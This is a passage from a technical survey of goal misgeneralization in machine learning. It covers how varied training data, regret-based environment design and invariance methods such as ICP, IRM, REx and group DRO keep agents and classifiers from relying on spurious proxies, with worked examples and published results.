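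failure rate ≈ β · N^(−0.229)

Doubling the number of locations, N, multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.229), or about 0.85, so halving the failure rate takes about 21 times as many locations. In Dwork and colleagues' theorem, about twice as many are enough, but the theorem covers a learner that minimises its worst error, and it counts whole environments rather than stretches of sidewalk.

The 15% figure is approximate. Each policy made 90 attempts, so a success rate near one half is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Each larger set of locations also contained the smaller ones, so the result at each size depends on one particular choice of places. The choice can matter a lot. Policies trained on the set of 8 locations got stuck spinning in circles in Kisumu, and this stopped only when the researchers added more locations.

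It's also unclear what the extra places contributed. Each location had its own robots, some with faulty magnetometers (the sensors that serve as a compass), so data from more locations averages over more faulty sensors as well as more streets. The failure rate counts every kind of failure, so it doesn't measure how quickly the habit of ignoring the destination disappears.

In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a set of simulated sidewalk tests, a model trained on 300 hours of data completed 75.9% of the route on curved blocks in computer-generated scenes, while a different model trained on 1,000 hours averaged 86.5%. This seems to suggest that hours of data matter more than the number of places, but the two models are separate, and a larger dataset often covers more places too. The same tests show that varied data has to be relevant to the task. ViNT, a navigation model trained on diverse data sources,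 completed only 15.4% of the route on straight blocks in the generated scenes, while a model trained on 50 hours of sidewalk data completed 77.9%.

### Habits that are the same everywhere

Pooling more places doesn't help with a shortcut that works in all of them. Suomela and colleagues ran into two of these.

When they trained the simple policies with an ordinary squared error, the policies learned to drive straight ahead unless they were about to hit something. Players drive straight most of the time, presumably in every country, so a policy that rarely turns has a low average error. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the error on each example by

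1 + 9|ω|,

where |ω| is the player's sharpest turning speed over the next second, on a scale from 0 to 1. An example with the sharpest possible turn then counts ten times as much as one without any turn. The effect is much like raising the share of distinguishing situations, and it required no new data, but someone had to notice the problem first.

The other shortcut involved memory. In a comparison of network designs, all trained on 1,024 hours from 32 locations, the best design saw only the latest image. A similar design that saw a sequence of recent images did worse. It seemed to rely too much on the similarity between successive images and react less to obstacles. In every location, a player's recent actions are a good guide to what the player does next.

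### A comparison that doesn't isolate geography

Suomela and colleagues' conclusion about variety is credible because they held the total amount of data fixed, kept the test sites out of training, and measured whether real robots arrived at their destinations. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, draws a similar conclusion about driving, but the comparison used can't support it.

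Jaiswal trained a model that receives the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users over 50 time steps. An encoder turns the first 30 steps into a list of 512 numbers, called a latent representation. A predictor then estimates the latent representation of the other 20 steps, and the mean squared error of this estimate is the "surprise score". A lower score supposedly means the model generalises better. Jaiswal used two public driving datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and tested every model on the validation part of Argoverse 2.

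| Training data | Number of scenarios | Mean surprise on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| Random sample of both collections | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| Both collections in full | 263,000 | 0.236 |

Jaiswal attributes the 16.5% difference between the first two rows to geographic diversity. But the mixed sample came from a pool of 63,000 nuPlan scenarios and 200,000 from Argoverse 2, which also supplied the validation scenarios. If the draw was uniform, about three quarters of the mixed training data came from the same cities and sensors as the test, although the validation scenarios were new to the model. The nuPlan model had trained on only one of those cities, Pittsburgh, which is in both collections. Training on the other test cities could therefore account for the whole difference.

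Jaiswal's geography labels are also misleading. Jaiswal counts nuPlan as "one geography", although it covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It also counts Argoverse 2 as one, although that dataset covers six American cities, of which Jaiswal names only Miami and Austin.

The scores also aren't comparable between models, because each model's own encoder produces the representation that its predictor has to match. Suppose one encoder maps very different traffic scenes to nearly the same numbers. Its predictor will have a small error even if it can't tell a quiet street from a busy junction. A fair comparison would require a common measure, such as the error in metres when predicting each car's future position.

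The third row should raise doubts, since training on 200,000 scenarios from the test collection itself scored barely better than training on nuPlan. Jaiswal suggests that the model learns something from nuPlan's dense intersections that it can't learn from Argoverse 2, but also reports that this score comes from a single training run, which became unstable. A sound experiment would train one model on scenarios from a single city and another on the same number from several cities, exclude the test cities from both, and score both models on the same physical quantity.

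### How often, and how far, the coin has to move

Researchers can't easily count how many training situations in a study of real cities distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but in a game they can set that number. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents and randomized the coin's position in a different share of the levels for each.

When coins were placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end of the level far less often. Larger shares reduced the problem further. Langosco and colleagues separately counted agents that died or got stuck, so this was an improvement in the goal and not just in skill. They also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin slightly less often than that, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.

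How much the feature varies also matters. In one maze game experiment, the cheese was placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the region was enlarged step by step. As it grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This makes sense because a mouse that first heads for the corner loses only a few steps if the cheese is nearby. Real cities may often differ only this mildly. If pedestrians in a second city cross a few metres from the painted stripes, a car that slows down at stripes will still do nearly the right thing there, so training will do little to correct it.

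### Letting an adversary choose the situations

Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary, but *regret-based environment design* doesn't require that knowledge. As the agent learns, an algorithm called the adversary keeps looking for the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The designers still need a reliable reward for the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the ideal version, called *minimax expected regret*. It looks for the policy π that achieves

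min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any probability distribution over the possible situations and G is the policy's expected regret, measured by the intended goal. In other words, the adversary picks the mix of situations that is worst for the policy, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad.

The adversary maximises regret rather than minimising returns because some situations are bad for every policy. In a maze where a wall seals off the cheese, every mouse scores 0. An adversary that minimised returns could keep choosing such mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. The mouse's regret in these mazes is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses other mazes.

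They prove in their second theorem that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. In their basic setting, the policy can see the whole situation, so some policy is optimal in every situation, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε under any mix of situations, including the one it meets in deployment.

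This result doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing situations in the original training data. One maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough to rule out a mouse that always runs to the corner, because the adversary can choose that maze every time and the mouse's regret there is 1.

The guarantee holds only if every deployment situation is one the adversary could have chosen. If the adversary only comes close to finding the worst case, the bound loosens in proportion to the gap. The bound also has to allow for some unavoidable regret when the agent can't see the whole situation. For example, a mouse that doesn't know where the cheese is has to search for it.

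### How the method did in practice

Real training methods only approximate this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them in the three kinds of maze from the previous section. *Prioritized level replay* draws mazes at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps the highest-regret mazes for training. *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to the mazes it has kept. In the main experiments, none of these edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

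In the maze with cheese in the corner, both regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%. Some versions of the regret-based methods needed even less than 1%. As the theory suggests, they succeeded by training on distinguishing mazes much more often than these came up in the random draws. The best version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was highly robust in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

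The results also show that an agent can be partly corrected. The researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze layout. The mouse succeeded in more of these positions when it was trained with better methods or with more mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

The methods failed when distinguishing mazes were very rare, because the adversary seldom found one to keep, and when there were none at all. Allowing more powerful edits, which could create distinguishing mazes, solved this. ACCEL then prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even though the original draws contained no such mazes.

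Poor estimates of regret were harder to deal with. The exact calculation relied on an algorithm that solves each maze, and nothing like it exists for most tasks. The practical alternative takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze and subtracts its current average return there. If an agent has never pursued the intended goal in some situation, this estimate leaves out the return it could gain by doing so. In the maze with keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation.

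### What recorded data can't supply

Regret-based training requires creating a situation, letting the policy act in it and observing the result. Recordings from real cities don't allow this, because the situation and the driver's action are already fixed.

A developer can borrow part of the idea by giving more weight to recordings where the system's action differs most from the human driver's. But the size of that difference doesn't reliably measure regret. If the driver passed a parked van on the left and the system would have waited behind it for a moment, the difference is large even though both actions may be fine. If the system would have braked half a second later than the driver did, the difference is small, but a pedestrian could be hurt. Reweighting also can't add situations that nobody recorded.

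Simulators have the opposite weakness, because they contain only the variation that someone built into them. One way to combine the two is to build the simulator from recordings. *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used videos of city tours in 24 countries to generate 160 interactive street scenes. The software identifies the objects in a video, estimates where each one stands and replaces it with a similar item from a library of about 100,000 3D models. One video can yield several scenes with the same layout but different benches, cars or paving. Navigation policies trained in these scenes improved along a power law as the number of scenes increased. The policies succeeded in up to 89.7% of attempts on 16 real streets, with two types of robot and no further training.

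An adversary could in principle rearrange a street simulated from video until the robot failed, but it would be limited to what the software extracts from the video, mainly the objects, the ground and the sky. A standard collision-avoidance program controls the simulated pedestrians and vehicles, so the simulation doesn't reproduce how people in a particular city cross the road. That is the difference between cities that would matter for a car that has learned to slow down at stripes.

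## Training for features that predict equally well everywhere

A developer who can't create new situations can still change which features training favours. Several methods look for features that have the same relationship to the right answer in every environment, rather than keeping any feature that lowers the average error.

### Testing every set of inputs

The approach began as a statistical test. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced *invariant causal prediction*, which uses the stability of direct causes to identify which inputs cause some quantity Y.

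The basic version assumes that Y is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, with the same weights and the same noise distribution in every environment. The inputs themselves may vary in any way. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a set of inputs, fit one linear regression to the data from all environments, and compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y.
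2. Compare the residuals in each environment with those in the others. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain, reject the set.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one, and report only the inputs that belong to all the sets that survive.

Suppose exposure to dust, X₁, makes a lung disease more severe, and doctors set the drug dose, X₂, according to severity. Severity Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and the dose is Y plus noise of variance 1. Two hospitals differ only in the variance of their patients' exposure, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The table gives the best weights in each hospital and the resulting residual variance.

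| Inputs used | First hospital | Second hospital | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Residual variance 2 | Residual variance 5 | No |
| Exposure | Weight 1, residual variance 1 | Weight 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| Dose | Weight 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | Weight 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Yes |

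Two sets remain, and exposure is the only variable in both, so the method reports exposure as a cause. It leaves out the dose, even though adding the dose would halve the error.

Now suppose exposure varies equally in both hospitals, as in the earlier smoking example, but doctors in the second hospital choose doses more erratically. Both sets that contain the dose fail. Exposure alone passes, but so does the empty set. No input belongs to every set that passes, so the method returns no inputs.

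If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability, every input the method reports is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes is one of the sets tested, and unless the test wrongly rejects it, any input shared by all the sets that pass must belong to it. The method may miss some or all of the causes, and with a single environment it should find none. More environments can only add to the identifiable causes, and the developer doesn't need to know what changed between them, which helps when the environments are real cities.

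Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of data set. Their method kept its rate of false causes within the intended 5%, while every other method they tried had a rate of 40% or more in some cases. Keeping the rate low required caution, so their method was the best at recovering exactly the right set of causes in only 23 of the 100 cases, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

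The basic guarantee also requires that no environment changes how Y arises from its causes, and that no hidden factor influences both Y and the inputs. If a local traffic law violates the first condition, the method will often reject every set of inputs and report nothing, which avoids a false answer but doesn't help developers. When developers divide one dataset into environments themselves, they must divide it by something that Y doesn't influence. For example, they could split patients by year of admission, but not by length of stay, which depends on how ill the patients were.

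Testing every set of inputs quickly becomes impractical, since 30 inputs give more than a billion sets. For a study of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to ten per target gene and then considered sets of at most three. Images pose a deeper problem. No individual pixel causes anything a developer would want to predict, so a network has to construct features before anyone can test whether they are stable.

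### From a test to a training objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes stability part of training. Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into two parts: Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, a classifier that turns the features into an answer. Write Rₑ(f) for the average error of a predictor f in environment e. IRM then seeks to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, given Φ, no other classifier has a lower error than w in any environment. A w∘Φ that satisfies this condition is an *invariant predictor*.

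IRM's condition is more lenient than the one in invariant causal prediction. It requires the best prediction from the features to be the same everywhere, but lets the remaining noise differ. In the earlier arithmetic example, where X₁ is the cause and X₂ the after-effect, a regression on X₁ alone leaves residuals with a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction rejects the right answer. IRM can accept it because the best weight on X₁ is 1 in both environments.

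IRM is hard to solve as stated because it is a two-level problem, in which checking a single choice of Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem in stages.

The researchers first replace the condition with a penalty that grows as w gets further from optimal. They use the slope of the error with respect to w, which is zero at an optimum, so its size indicates how far w is from optimal. Using the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment would be simpler, but it would push training that proceeds by small improvements away from the solution. Suppose Φ passes on X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by a number c. Reducing c should bring the predictor closer to ignoring X₂, but the best classifier compensates by putting a larger weight on X₂. The distance therefore grows as c shrinks, then suddenly drops to zero when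 c reaches zero. The slope changes smoothly with c.

There's also a redundancy to remove. Doubling every feature and halving w leaves the predictor unchanged, so one can fix w and let Φ do all the adjusting. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing w at the single number 1 is enough. Φ then becomes the whole predictor, and the practical version, IRMv1, is to

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

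If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the error in some environment, the predictor isn't optimal there and incurs a penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The arithmetic example shows why this can single out the cause. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ with squared error, half the slope in an environment with variance σ² is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

For this to be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The first term in IRMv1 is lower when a = 1, because that predictor uses only the cause and has errors of 10 and 20, while the a = 0 predictor always gives 0 and has errors of 20 and 40. The penalty needs a large weight, though, because the pooled rule that relies on X₂ has an error below 1 in both environments.

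Two environments suffice here, but the general theorem for linear data requires about d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ retains. With 20 inputs and 10 features, that is 12 environments. A predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across every environment that the theorem's assumptions allow. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear predictors such as neural networks.

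### Penalising the worst error, or unequal errors

Two other families of methods use only the size of the error in each environment. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the error of the worst environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduced *risk extrapolation*, or REx, which also penalises differences between the errors. REx has two versions, MM-REx and V-REx. The comparison of objectives below assumes m environments with equal amounts of data from each.

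| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | Σₑ Rₑ |
| Group DRO | maxₑ Rₑ |
| MM-REx | (1 − mκ) · maxₑ Rₑ + κ · Σₑ Rₑ, with κ ≤ 0 |
| V-REx | Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) |
| IRMv1 | Σₑ Rₑ + λ · Σₑ (slope in e)² |

Group DRO minimises a predictor's error in the worst training environment. This prepares the predictor for any mixture of those environments, because no mixture can produce a higher error than the worst environment alone. MM-REx also allows environments to have negative weights, down to a limit κ, and setting κ to zero gives group DRO. The negative weights penalise a predictor whose error rises from one environment to another, in case the error keeps rising in the same direction. V-REx has the same aim but adds the variance of the errors across environments to the training loss. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

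Under a REx penalty, a predictor can improve its score by increasing its error in the easiest environment. This makes sense because low error in one environment can be a sign that the predictor is using something peculiar to that environment.

### The coloured digits, worked through

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows how the objectives differ. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that recognises shapes perfectly is right 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

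| Classifier relies on | Error in first training environment | Error in second | Error in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |

Pooled training produces a classifier that relies on colour, because colour has an average error of 15%, against 25% for shape. Using both features doesn't help, because a classifier that minimises training errors will follow the colour whenever the two disagree. This result depends on the flipped labels, since without them shape would always predict the label correctly and relying on colour would not reduce training error.

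Group DRO also selects colour, because colour's worst training error is 20% and shape's is 25%. Changing the mixture of the two environments makes no difference, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in any mixture. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. If the proxy gives the lowest error under every such average, group DRO will learn it.

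V-REx can favour shape instead of colour if β is large enough. Colour's errors, 0.2 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.0025, and shape's have a variance of zero. Colour's total is therefore 0.30 + 0.0025β and shape's is 0.50, so V-REx favours shape only if β exceeds 80 (or 40 if the errors are averaged instead of summed). With a smaller β, the classifier would still rely on colour.

With MM-REx, the threshold is κ = −0.5, which gives the worse environment a weight of 1.5 and the better one a weight of −0.5. Colour's weighted error is then 1.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the same as shape's, and any more negative κ favours shape. At κ = −7, colour's weighted error is 90%, which is its error in the test environment. The test environment therefore lies on the line through the two training environments, far beyond them.

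IRM rejects colour because it predicts a digit's label with 80% reliability in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that assigns a probability of 85% is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. Shape is 75% reliable in every environment, so the same shape-based classifier is best in all of them. This argument depends on a measure of error that takes confidence into account. If only right and wrong answers counted, following the colour would be optimal in both training environments, and IRM's condition would allow it.

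Neural networks behaved much as the calculations predict. The accuracies below are from Krueger and colleagues, who reused the settings Arjovsky and colleagues chose for IRM.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
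| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM and both versions of REx lowered training accuracy by about 15 points but raised test accuracy by about 50, to within a few points of a network given the images without colour. The results are less impressive than they look because some of them, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, relied on tuning with the test data, which a developer facing an unknown city wouldn't have.

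### Grouping by the suspected proxy

Group DRO fails on the coloured digits because each group is an environment. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead form a group for each combination of the right answer and a feature they already suspect of being a proxy. For the digits, one group would contain the red digits whose label usually goes with green. A classifier that relies on colour gets every example in this group wrong, while one that relies on shape gets 25% wrong in every group. With these groups, Group DRO would choose shape from the same images. A developer who can name the proxy therefore doesn't need environments where it is weaker, as long as the data contain some exceptions to it.

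Large networks complicate this because they can fit every training example. The worst group's training error is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, hypothesises that networks fit the data by quickly learning a simple pattern that covers most examples and memorising the exceptions. Lopez-Paz also argues that a true rule can have a higher training error than a spurious one, as shape does in Colored MNIST.

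Sagawa and colleagues observed the problem when training models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of which showed blond men. Under ordinary training conditions, pooled training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and each had a test accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group. They then added a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevented a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell slightly to 37.8% with pooled training. With the same kind of penalty on the Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% with pooled training. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs in that set show a waterbird on land.

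### Choosing between IRM and REx

Whether IRM or REx is more suitable depends on how the environments differ. REx penalizes unequal errors, but some environments are harder to predict than others. In the arithmetic example, predicting from the cause X₁ gives errors of 10 and 20, while the pooled rule that relies on the after-effect X₂ gives about 0.92 and 0.96. REx would choose the wrong rule whatever the value of β, because its errors are both lower and closer to equal. Krueger and colleagues found that REx performed poorly when the noise in the answer differed between environments, and that IRM handled such cases. If pedestrians in one city behave more erratically than in another, REx may push a car towards equally poor predictions in both.

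REx outperforms IRM when the environments contain different mixtures of inputs. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour, and V-REx outperformed IRM in all three. When a relation holds everywhere but some inputs are rare, any good predictor is already invariant, so IRM's penalty does not help. REx still gives more weight to the environment with the higher error.

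REx also has a theoretical guarantee, but its conditions are demanding. In a linear system, a predictor whose errors are exactly equal across environments must use the true causal weights if, for each input, three of the environments fix that input at different values. With any other weights, the errors could be equal only if all three values solved the same quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. An experimenter might be able to set each input in turn, but the differences between cities don't isolate inputs this way.

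### From predictions to actions

An agent's policy can depend on spurious features just as a classifier can. Krueger and colleagues added such features to the observations of simulated agents that learned to walk or to spin an object. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ordinary training.

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies IRM's condition to actions. It replaces the classifier with a rule π that chooses an action from the features, and it replaces the error with the return. The goal of training is to find features for which a single π achieves the highest possible return in every environment.

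This is again a two-level problem, and the researchers solve it approximately by treating it as a game, an idea from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The training algorithm goes through the environments in turn, adjusting each one's policy to raise the return that the averaged policy earns there, while holding the others fixed. Under some technical conditions, the invariant policies correspond to the points where changing any single environment's policy would not raise the return in that environment. In practice, the researchers use the raw observations as the features and train only the policies.

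They compared this with pooled training in three simulated tasks. In the control task, a controller receives the true state of a system along with 1,000 irrelevant readings, and each environment scrambles those readings differently.

| Task | Varied in training | Test | Pooled training | Invariant policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal (reward) | Red and green keys | Grey keys | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
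| Control with irrelevant readings (cost, lower is better) | 2 versions of the readings | A new version | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.8 ± 3.5 |
| Open a door with a hook (success rate) | Hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 | Friction of 1.5 | 78.2% ± 13.7 | 81.0% ± 12.6 |

The gain on the key task, which was meant to be the clearest example, is modest. Both methods earned 0.94 with red and green keys. With grey keys, their average rewards differ by less than the variation between pooled training's ten runs, so the improvement in consistency is more convincing. The task also isn't a close match for the problem of proxies, because red and green keys both opened the door and colour never predicted the right action. Grey keys were probably difficult because the colour was unfamiliar. The simulator represents red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5.

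The benefit was larger in the control task, where more environments also helped. Increasing the number of training environments from two to ten lowered the cost to 43.2, compared with 68.8 for pooled training. A controller that received only the true state had a cost of 32.1. Part of the gain doesn't require the invariance condition, since pooled training with a deliberately oversized policy reached 51.4.

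The success rates in the door task are too close to settle much, but the learned behaviours differ. Pooled training produced a policy that pushed the door with the outside of the hook in three of five runs, and one that mixed pushing with hooking the handle in another. Invariant policy optimisation learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs. Both techniques succeed in training, but pushing works best when the hinge moves easily and is less reliable when friction is high. The two techniques are much like a proxy and an intended goal in this respect.

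*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies environments that have the same underlying states and dynamics but give the agent different observations, as when a camera films the same scene from several angles. It offers two methods. The first, for when the individual variables are known, applies invariant causal prediction repeatedly, starting from the reward and working back to everything that influences it. The second, for when the agent has only images or other raw observations, learns features with a penalty similar to IRM's.

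In CoinRun, tracing the causes of the reward should lead to contact with the coin, and then to the positions of the agent and the coin. The method would exclude the end wall only if the coin's position relative to the wall varied across environments. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for certain classes of environment, their method finds the causal features with high probability. In their experiments, it generalised to new observations better than training on one environment, or on several without the invariance condition.

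### Imitating experts from recordings

These methods for agents need a reward, and Sonar and colleagues' method also needs a simulator. A developer with footage of human drivers may have neither. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) uses only recordings of what experts observed and did in several environments.

One imitation-learning method assumes that every observation combines a state, which the expert's action depends on, with noise that doesn't affect the action. It also assumes that the state behaves the same way in every environment and only the noise differs. The method learns a separate representation of each. It trains the state representation so that a second network can't predict from it which environment an example came from, and it minimises the information that the two representations share. Together, the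 two must still contain enough information to predict the next observation. The policy then imitates the expert using only the state representation, with a further penalty for actions that would lead to situations unlike those in the recordings.

Bica and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks and on hospital records. In three of the simulations, they added copies of some state variables. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the test. In the fourth, a video game, they rotated the picture 10 degrees to the left or right for training and kept it upright for the test. Their method consistently earned higher returns in the test environments than the alternatives did.

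The hospital task was to imitate doctors' decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The researchers added variables that matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test environment. Because the decision is yes or no, a model can predict it well in training by choosing the opposite of what these variables indicate, so the setup closely resembles Colored MNIST.

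| Method | Agreement with doctors in the test |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 78.3% |
| Plain imitation with IRMv1's penalty | 79.1% |
| Best existing imitation method | 79.4% |
| The same method with IRMv1's penalty | 76.6% |
| Invariant causal imitation learning | 85.5% |

The gain is clear, but even plain imitation must have relied mostly on the patients' real measurements rather than the proxy, since a policy that relied on reversing the added variables would have been right only about 20% of the time in the test. Simply adding IRMv1's penalty to existing imitation methods generally didn't help, and it made training less stable.

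All the environments in this test came from the same hospital database, and the researchers created the difference between them artificially. Real hospitals would fit the method's assumptions less well. If one hospital admits sicker patients, then a patient's true condition helps reveal which hospital they are in, and a representation that hides which hospital it is has to discard some information about that condition. Arjovsky and colleagues had raised this objection to methods that force features to have the same distribution everywhere. They argued that a genuine cause may be more common in one place than another, and that its relation to the right answer should stay the same instead.

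## How training for invariance fails, and how to recognise it

A predictor trained for invariance can still rely on a proxy even when the invariance penalty is close to zero. This can happen for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another, so a developer has to work out which failure has occurred.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label y is either +1 or −1. Every feature is normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. This mean is the same in every environment for legitimate features but differs between environments for spurious ones. The learner gets unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error. They prove that for linear predictors, barring exceptional coincidences, the best solution under invariant risk minimization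 (IRM) uses only the legitimate features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

With fewer environments, the learner can combine spurious features so that the differences between environments cancel out. Suppose one legitimate feature has an average of y, two spurious features have averages of y times the numbers in the table, and each feature has a variance of 1.

| City | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature | Their sum, divided by √2 |
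|---|---|---|---|
| First training city | 2 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Second training city | 1 | 2 | 2.12 |
| New city | −2 | −1 | −2.12 |

The combination in the last column has the same relation to the label in both training cities, so one classifier is optimal in both and IRM's penalty is zero. Used alone, the combination is right 98% of the time in training, and the legitimate feature 84%. A classifier that uses both is right 99% of the time, so IRM selects it over one that uses the legitimate feature alone. In the new city it is right only about 7% of the time. REx doesn't help either, because the errors in the two training cities are identical. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and several other alternatives.

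In the earlier example of drug doses and monitoring, three hospitals didn't rule out a misleading combination because their habits happened to change together. No such coincidence is needed here, because a combination like this always exists when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments' averages are linearly independent. A third training city with averages of 1 and 1 would rule this one out.

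Zhou and colleagues' rank condition also requires one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, yet in their simulations four environments were enough for 16 spurious features. This is probably because they evaluated each method by the individual features it selected, whereas IRM can mix features freely.

Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a street scene has, but it probably has more than any dataset has cities. The problem doesn't show up in the training cities, because the error and the penalty are both low in all of them. To check for it, developers can leave out one city, retrain on the rest, and compute the penalty in the city left out. If the penalty is much higher there, the other cities weren't enough. Developers can then add cities that differ in new ways, or remove by hand the input features they suspect are spurious.

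### Invariance that ends where the training data end

Each new environment further limits how a linear predictor can rely on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning does not hold for non-linear predictors such as neural networks.

They construct a predictor that behaves in two different ways. Around the average spurious features of each training environment, for each label, they draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all the examples. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the legitimate features. Outside, it uses everything, just as pooled training would. The share of training examples that fall outside is at most

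exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where dₑ is the number of spurious dimensions and ε, which is greater than 1, sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, the share is about 3 in 100 trillion. No realistic dataset would contain even one such example, so this predictor would look just like a truly invariant one.

In a new environment moderately far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor almost always gives the same answers as one trained on the pooled data. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction.

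The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly, but not that training a real network would produce it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, since the predictor has to memorise where each one lies. Real cities share many kinds of street, so the construction applies less well to them.

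One way to look for this failure is to change a suspected feature to values outside its training range. For the car that might slow down at stripes, this could mean painting the stripes a colour that no training city uses. If the predictions stay the same under ordinary changes but shift under this one, the invariance may hold only near the training data. Training on the whole range of conditions would address this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that pooled training or group DRO should then do just as well as training for invariance.

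### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

IRM requires that no other way of turning the features into answers would reduce the error in any environment. IRMv1, its practical version, checks only whether scaling all the outputs up or down would do so.

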